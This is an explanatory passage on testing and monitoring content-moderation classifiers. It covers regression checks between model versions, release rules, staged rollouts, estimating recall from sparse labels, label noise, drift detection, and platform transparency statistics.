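An update that does better on a fixed set of attacks can still do worse against others. The Images 2.5 card reports that, on OpenAI's own prompts for sexual content, the share of violating images that would have reached the user fell from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 1.04% for Flare, which is consistent with a drop from four failures to two. But EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that in 2026 the security company White Circle's automated attacks produced prohibited nude images in 7.8% of attempts on Flare, up from 3.3% for its predecessor. The rate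 for Google's Nano Banana 2.1 was 20.7%, up from 9.5%. The tests covered whole systems and did not establish what caused the increases.

### Robustness-congruent training

Angioni and colleagues measured robustness negative flips in seven adversarially trained models from RobustBench. They used 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images and allowed each image value to change by up to 8/255. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips.

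They then chose ten updates in which the new model improved on both ordinary and attacked images but had a robustness negative flip rate above 3%. For each update they compared four strategies:

- Replacement puts the new model in place without further training.
- Positive-congruent training fine-tunes the new model on unaltered images, using Yan and colleagues' penalty.
- Positive-congruent adversarial training does the same with images altered to fool the model.
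- Robustness-congruent adversarial training also uses altered images but changes the penalty.

The last strategy minimises this loss:

loss = γ × L(f(x′), y) + α × D(f(x′), f_new(x′)) + β × (1 if the old model is right on x′, otherwise 0) × D(f(x′), f_old(x′))

Here x′ is the altered image, f is the model being trained, f_new is the new model before fine-tuning, and D is the distance between two models' scores. L is the ordinary loss, and the three weights add up to 1. As in other adversarial training, the software chooses the alterations that make the total loss as large as possible. The trained model should therefore stay close to f_new in general and copy the old model only where the old model still classifies the altered image correctly.

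Averaged over the ten updates, the published results are:

| Strategy | Error rate, unaltered images | Negative flips | Error rate under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| Positive-congruent training | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| Positive-congruent adversarial training | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| Robustness-congruent adversarial training | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

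Positive-congruent training did the most damage under attack, but a team that tested only unaltered images would have chosen it because it had the fewest errors and the fewest negative flips on them. In the worst of the ten updates, it cut errors on unaltered images from 12.9% to 5.4% but raised errors under attack from 40.7% to 84.1%.

Robustness-congruent training avoided that damage, but compared with simple replacement it lowered robustness negative flips by an average of only 0.18 percentage points, fewer than four of the 2,000 images. In three of the ten updates, these flips increased. The gain was clearer on unaltered images, where the method reduced both errors and negative flips without losing much robustness. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that their method only mitigates the problem.

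These percentages probably don't carry over to content classifiers. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten equally common classes, while content classifiers handle much larger images, rare violations and disputed labels. The basic finding should still hold, because two classifiers can do badly on different kinds of input whatever they classify, and an average doesn't show which kinds.

A low rate of robustness negative flips can also mean that the old version had little robustness to lose. If an attack already defeats the old version on nearly every image, almost none of them can flip. Dividing the number of flips by the number of images on which the old version withstood attack measures the loss better. In the ten updates, the old models withstood attack on about 58% of the images, so the new models lost robustness on about one in twelve of those. For an undefended content classifier, the operator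 would learn more from the attack success rate.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A release rule needs a baseline. The obvious choice is the version now in use, which makes it a rolling baseline because it changes with every release. A pinned baseline is an older version that stays the same until the operator deliberately replaces it. As SESG's release rule showed, a rolling baseline lets small losses add up. With its tolerance of 5 points, applied here to recall instead of F1, six rounds of the largest permitted loss would look like this:

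| Round | Recall | Against the previous version | Against the pinned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | | |
| 1 | 90% | −5 points | −5 points |
| 2 | 85% | −5 points | −10 points |
| 3 | 80% | −5 points | −15 points |
| 4 | 75% | −5 points | −20 points |
| 5 | 70% | −5 points | −25 points |
| 6 | 65% | −5 points | −30 points |

The rolling rule permits all six releases, even though the classifier goes from missing one violation in twenty to missing more than one in three. A 5-point limit measured against the pinned version would have blocked the second release.

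Small losses can build up quickly when releases come close together. PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* dates the release of Images 2.5 to 8 September 2026 and Images 2.6 to 4 November, eight weeks later. The card for Images 2.5 compares it only with Images 2.0, so it could not show a slow decline that began earlier.

Holding each category to its best past score would penalise good versions, because the best score is likely to be high partly by chance. On 400 violating images, a classifier with a true recall of 95% will typically score a point or so above or below that by chance, so the best of six such scores would be about 1.4 points too high on average. Using one actual version as the baseline avoids this, and the operator can rerun that version whenever the regression set grows or the policy changes.

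### What a release rule might contain

A workable rule could look like this, with limits that are only examples:

| What the team checks | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| New threat | At least 90% recall on examples kept out of training |
| Each existing category, against the version in use | Recall no more than 2 points lower, even at the worst end of the interval |
| Each existing category, against the pinned version | Recall no more than 3 points lower |
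| Permitted near-matches in each category | False positive rate no more than 0.5 points higher |
| A short list of severe, unambiguous violations | No negative flips |
| Newly computed attacks in each category | Attack success rate no more than 2 points higher |

The limits determine how many items the test needs. If 3% of a category's violating items flip and the gains and losses cancel out, it takes about 290 items to reduce the uncertainty to 2 points and about 1,150 to reduce it to 1 point. For rare harms the operator may not have that many, in which case a person will have to decide on weaker evidence.

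A regression set also becomes less informative with use. A team that keeps adjusting a version until it passes will gradually fit its choices to those particular items. A second set that the team opens only just before release would help show whether this has happened.

If a new version catches an urgent threat but fails the rule on an older category, the operator can keep the old main classifier and add a small one for the new threat, as suggested earlier. When a flag from either classifier counts, the addition can cause new false alarms but no new missed violations, and false alarms are easier to measure before release.

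### Trying the new version on live traffic

A regression set can't contain everything that users upload, so the operator can first run the new version on live traffic while only the old version's verdicts take effect. This shows whether the new version is fast enough and whether it flags far more than the old one.

It also produces a useful list of disagreements. As an invented example, take a million images, of which the old version flags 10,940 and the new one 11,500. Reviewers label a random 200 of the images that only one version flagged:

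| | Images | Violating in the sample | Estimated violating | Estimated permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the old version | 740 | 60 of 200 | 222 | 518 |
| Flagged only by the new version | 1,300 | 20 of 200 | 130 | 1,170 |

The new version would catch about 92 fewer violating images and wrongly flag about 652 more permitted ones. The operator can estimate both changes from 400 labels without knowing how many violations both versions missed, because those images do not affect either number.

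A trial without enforcement can't show how attackers will respond, because they never see the new version's verdicts. It is also less informative for live voice calls, where interrupting the speaker would have changed the rest of the conversation. Even in a trial, if only the new version flags an image as child sexual abuse material, the operator shouldn't let the image pass and should send the flag to a reviewer.

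### Releasing in stages and going back

The operator can then enforce the new version for 1% of users, then 10%, then half, then everyone. The first stage mainly catches large faults. With a million uploads a day, 0.1% of them violating, 1% of the traffic would contain only about ten violating images, too few to measure recall. But the old version would flag about 109 of those 10,000 uploads, so a jump to 200 would stand out on the first day.

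Assigning whole accounts to a version is better than assigning individual uploads. If each upload had an even chance of going to either version, someone with an image that only one version blocks could keep uploading it until it reached the other. Four tries would get it through about 94% of the time.

The team should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as a doubling of successful appeals or a sharp rise in flags in one category. A reliable rollback has to restore everything that affects the verdict, including the weights, the thresholds, the policy text and the software that resizes images or samples video frames. Running the old weights with the new threshold, for example, would be a third version that nobody has tested.

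Restoring the previous version doesn't reverse the decisions the faulty one has already made, so the operator needs a record of which version judged each item. With that record, it can lift wrongful suspensions and recheck the material that the faulty version let through. Restoring the previous version also reopens the gap that the update was meant to close, so the team may want to keep a small classifier for the new threat running until the update is fixed.

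## How is accuracy tracked in use, when most content is never labelled?

After a release, the operator knows which items the classifier flagged but not which violations it missed. Reviewing a random sample of flags gives a good estimate of precision. Estimating recall takes far more labels, because reviewers must find rare violations among everything the classifier passed. Operators therefore combine small labelled samples with signals that need no labels, such as shifts in the classifier's scores. Nearly all the published evidence comes from social media platforms rather than AI products, and some of it covers only text.

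### Why recall is harder to estimate than precision

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000,000 items and flags 10,000, of which 6,000 are violations, so its precision is 60%. The operator can estimate this by reviewing a random sample of the flags. If 240 of 400 sampled flags are violations, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus about 5 points.

For recall, the operator also has to know how many violations are among the 990,000 unflagged items. Suppose a random sample of 2,000 contains two:

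misses = 990,000 × 2 ÷ 2,000 = 990

recall = 6,000 ÷ (6,000 + 990) ≈ 86%

Two is a very small count to base this on. The exact 95% interval for two violations in 2,000 runs from about 0.012% to 0.36%, which gives a wide range for recall:

| | Misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest misses compatible with the sample | 120 | 98% |
| Best estimate | 990 | 86% |
| Most misses compatible with the sample | 3,570 | 63% |

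The classifier might be missing anywhere from one violation in 50 to more than one in three. Estimating the misses to within 20% by random sampling would take about 96,000 labels, or 800 hours of work at 30 seconds per label. That would narrow recall to between about 83% and 88%.

When harmful content is rare, overall accuracy can hide how much of it a classifier misses. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied how platforms could comply with an EU law that requires them to report the accuracy of automated moderation. They built a keyword filter for 1.7 million news comments, about 6% of them toxic. The filter judged nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

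### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed violations are usually more common among items that scored just below the threshold, so the operator can take more of the sample from there. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the operator splits the same 2,000 labels between two score bands:

| Score | Unflagged items | Sampled | Violations found | Items each one represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
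| 0.3 to 0.8 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 40 | 960 |
| Below 0.3 | 950,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 950 | 0 |

Reweighting counts each violation as the number of items it represents. Without it, 24 violations in 2,000 labels would give an estimate of 11,880 misses instead of 960. The 95% interval for the upper band is about 620 to 1,420 misses, which gives a recall between 81% and 91%, a much narrower range than 63% to 98%.

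That range assumes the lower band contains no misses. Finding none in 1,000 items is compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 2,850 misses, which would lower recall to 61%. The operator can support the assumption by pooling samples over time. If 30 weekly samples of 1,000 contained no violations, the upper bound would fall from 2,850 to about 95 misses a week, provided the traffic had stayed the same.

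An attack breaks that condition. A sensible attacker pushes the score well below the threshold, where the operator samples least. If 500 doctored images arrived this week and all scored below 0.3, recall would fall from about 86% to 80%, but a sample of 1,000 from that band would have only a 41% chance of including any of them. The pooled samples from earlier weeks would make recall look higher than it is, because they predate the attack.

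Sorting the items with a different model from the one being checked should help, since an image altered to fool one encoder often fails to fool another. Wei and colleagues used a separate model to sort the comments their filter had passed. In their simulation, this reduced the number of labels needed by up to half, though they didn't test it against attacks.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a continuous version that Pinterest runs every day. It measures prevalence, which they define as the share of views that go to violating content. Each item's chance of selection depends on this weight:

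weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

Pinterest normally sets ν and γ to 1, so an image with a score of 0.6 is roughly 60 times as likely to be sampled as an equally popular one with a score of 0.01. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero, and dividing by the chance of selection corrects for the uneven sampling. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes similar methods at YouTube.

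In production, this raised the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, it narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with sampling by views alone. But raising γ to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights. Dobi and colleagues also made the simulated scores less informative, which widened the interval by up to 63% but caused almost no bias. This suggests that gradual drift would not bias the estimate much. During an attack, the estimate could still be right on average over many days, but most days' samples would contain no doctored images, and occasionally a single doctored image would make the estimate jump.

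### When the labels are wrong

The estimate of 990 misses rests on two labels. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of permitted items as violating, a sample of 2,000 will contain about two such mistakes, so all 990 misses could be imaginary. More generally:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here r is the labeller's recall and f is their false positive rate. When violations are rare, f matters much more than r. An expert could check both items labelled as violations in the sample within minutes, which would remove most of the risk from false positives but wouldn't find violations that the reviewers had overlooked.

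Simple agreement between reviewers can look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers label 1,000 items, each marks 10 as violating, and they agree on only five of those. They agree on 99% of all items, but reviewers who picked 10 items each at random would agree on 98.02%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

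A low kappa often means the policy is unclear. A high one doesn't prove that the labels are right, because reviewers may all misread the policy in the same way. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) therefore also compares reviewers' decisions with a "golden set" labelled by experts. On adult content, the majority verdict of three ordinary reviewers had 4.0 points higher recall than a single reviewer and a 2.8-point lower false positive rate. A single reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 2.8% of the permitted items in that set, though the set deliberately includes many hard cases.

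Pinterest now uses language models for most of this labelling, which Dobi and colleagues say costs less than a tenth as much at comparable quality. Individual models varied widely, so each model and prompt needs its own test. With a prompt designed to limit false alarms, GPT-5 had a false positive rate 0.5 points below that of a single reviewer, but its recall was 10.3 points lower. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false positive rate 57.2 points above the reviewer's. These figures don't describe Pinterest's production system, which combines several models.

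A poor labelling model could make the recall estimate useless. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model labelled 1.25 million news comments. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.25, and it wrongly flagged 18.8% of the permitted comments. At that rate, it would wrongly label about 375 items as violations in a sample of 2,000 unflagged items. The test used text, and toxicity is a vaguer category than many in a content policy.

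### What monitoring without labels can detect

The classifier scores every item anyway, so comparing this week's scores with last week's takes almost no extra work. If the number of items scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 suddenly doubles, the cause could be a new kind of content or a fault in the software that resizes images. A large false-alarm attack would probably increase the number of items scoring above the threshold. But reviewers can't tell from the scores alone whether the extra flags are correct, and 500 successful evasions among 950,000 low-scoring items would be too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

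An operator can also convert scores into an expected number of violations. If labelled samples have shown that 5% of items scoring 0.6 to 0.7 break the policy, then 20,000 such items imply about 1,000 violations. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a substitute measure for Pinterest's product experiments, where repeated labelling would be too slow and expensive. Dobi and colleagues describe this measure as based on the same kind of conversion. The conversion holds only while the share of violations at a given score stays the same, and an attack changes that share.

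Embeddings, the vectors that represent each item's content, can reveal a change in subject or style even if the scores stay the same. Tian and colleagues sort images into 256 clusters of similar content and compare two collections using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the first and second collections that fall in cluster i, and mᵢ is their average. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. They use it to compare the golden set with live traffic, but an operator could also use it to compare two weeks of traffic.

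The measure depends on how much content changes, not on how harmful it is. Treating everything else as a single cluster, if a baking craze raises one cluster from 5% to 15% of traffic, the divergence is about 0.021. If a cluster of extremist posters doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the divergence is about 0.00012, roughly 170 times smaller. Looking for groups of unusual items, as SESG's novelty score does, is better suited to small threats, but both methods could miss a familiar-looking picture with a new forbidden symbol.

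Disagreement between two classifiers is the most direct clue to missed violations. Suppose a second classifier flags 3,000 of the 990,000 items that the main one passed, and reviewers find that 20% of a sample of those 3,000 are violations. The main classifier caught 6,000 violations and missed about 600 of these, so its recall is probably no higher than 6,000 ÷ 6,600, or 91%. The true figure could be much lower, because this count leaves out violations that both classifiers missed. In UnsafeBench, for example, both Q16 and GPT-4V passed 58 hateful images. Shared misses are probably more common when the classifiers share an encoder or training data. A rise in disagreement also doesn't show which classifier has become worse.

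### One chart, four possible causes

A change in measured accuracy or prevalence can come from the traffic, the policy, the reviewers' labels or the classifier. Meta's published prevalence figures show three of these. The table takes the late-2025 changes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the later ones from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026):

| Content and period | Share of views before | Share of views after | Meta's explanation |
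|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence on Facebook, late 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | Changes to detection technology |
| Nudity on Instagram, late 2025 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | Changes to reviewer training and workflows |
| Nudity on Facebook, first half of 2026 | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Graphic violence on Facebook, first half of 2026 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

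The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half. Meta attributes the rise to how reviewers labelled the samples, but nobody outside the company can check this from the published figures.

A policy change can have the same effect. Suppose a classifier catches 1,900 of the 2,000 violating items in a test set, a recall of 95%. If a new policy bans 100 more items in the set, all of which the classifier passes, recall falls to 1,900 ÷ 2,100, or about 90%, although neither the classifier nor the content has changed. To measure this effect, Pinterest's experts relabel the golden set under the new policy and count the items whose labels change.

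An operator can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Suspected cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Traffic | Run one version on stored random samples from both periods, and have the same reviewers label both under one policy |
| Policy | Have the same experts label one sample under the old and new policies |
| Reviewers' labels | Ask current reviewers to relabel an old sample without showing them the old labels |
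| Classifier | Run both versions, each with its own threshold, on the same labelled items |

For these checks, the operator must keep a random sample of past items, as far as the law allows, and record the classifier version, threshold and policy that applied to each. When an alert fires, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends the ones that most affect the estimate to experts. Relabelling first makes sense because it rules out labelling mistakes before anyone retrains the classifier.

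### Keeping a regression set useful

A regression set gradually becomes a worse guide to live performance, even if nobody changes it. One cause is leakage, where test items get into the training data. This can happen without anyone copying the test file, such as when users repost a cropped test image that the team then collects and labels for training, or when someone generates training examples from a test item. Public collections can leak too, and *"You" Is Not Toxic* marks classifiers that had trained partly on labels from its test collection.

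Perceptual hashes can find near copies of test items in the training data, and comparing embeddings can find reworked versions. Test results may also point to this leakage. Suppose a new version of a classifier catches 96% of the old test items in a category but only 88% of newly collected ones. The new items might simply be harder. But if the previous version caught 89% and 87%, the new version gained seven points on the old items and only one on the new items, so leakage is a likely explanation.

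New media formats can also make a golden set unrepresentative. A classifier can keep scoring well on a set of ordinary photographs while its recall falls on AI-generated images, which some classifiers judge less accurately. Tian and colleagues look for gaps by training a model to predict, from an image's embedding, whether it belongs to the golden set. They then give experts the images that seem least likely to belong. This broadens the set efficiently, but results on images chosen for being unusual don't measure recall in ordinary traffic.

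When experts relabel items after a policy change, the team should also keep the old labels. A gain in one category can hide a loss in another, as in the earlier self-harm example, so Tian and colleagues seem wrong to argue that a good overall result against the new labels rules out damage to older rules that still apply.

It is practical to keep a fixed core of test items and renew the rest. With 10,000 items, for example, the team could keep 4,000 permanently and replace 1,500 of the other 6,000 every quarter, so each of those stays for a year. The team should run the same classifier version on the outgoing and incoming items to see how much of any change in the score comes from the new items being easier or harder. Retired items can go into the training data, but core items never should.

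The fixed core allows comparison with versions from years ago, while newer items show whether the classifier keeps up with current content. Pinterest uses its golden set in both ways to check its labelling model. Pinterest also reruns an unchanged model and prompt on a fixed version of the set, so any significant change in the results points to a technical fault. Meta reports that one such fault, a bug in late 2025, more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period.

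### What platforms and regulators publish

Meta first published global precision figures in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was wrong. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company labels a sample of these actions, sometimes using two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements. The figures combine decisions by people and automated systems, so they don't measure any single classifier.

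Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted in a quarter. This is compatible with 91% precision, although it sounds far better. If a platform removes 1% of all content and 9% of those removals are wrong, it has wrongly removed 0.09% of all content.

For the EU, TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. For the second half, Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The two figures may not cover the same decisions, since the first describes TikTok's moderation systems in general and the second only automated decisions, so accuracy didn't necessarily fall. Removals also rose from about 27.8 million in the first half to 112 million in the second, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Worldwide, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025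 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 175.3 million videos removed in the last quarter of 2025 and 8.4 million reinstated, or 4.8%. If every reinstatement corrected a mistake made that quarter, precision was at most about 95%, and wrong removals that nobody challenged would lower it further.

Appeals are a poor substitute for sampling because people choose whether to appeal. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* illustrates this problem using Meta's enforcement against nudity in late 2024.

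Enforcement actions roughly doubled in one quarter, appeals stayed level, and successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that more permitted content was caught, but these figures don't measure how much, because some groups of users appeal more readily than others.

Independent appeals have the same limitation. Appeals Centre Europe is a certified body that hears disputes about content that platforms removed or left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). According to Euronews (2026), the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them. People bring the cases they most strongly dispute, so this figure is not the error rate for hate speech in general. RTÉ reports that a high number of the centre's decisions went to users by default.

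The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that accuracy should mean precision and recall, reported separately. Davy considers the figures published so far essentially meaningless.

Standard reporting templates have not yet solved the problem. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to use them, from eight large platforms, and found problems with consistency and completeness in all eight. The platforms also sent 630 million records of individual moderation decisions to a public EU database for the second half of 2025. The records don't identify the content that each decision was about, so outside researchers can't relabel a sample to estimate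 precision. Researchers also can't estimate recall, because the database has no record of violations that the platforms missed.
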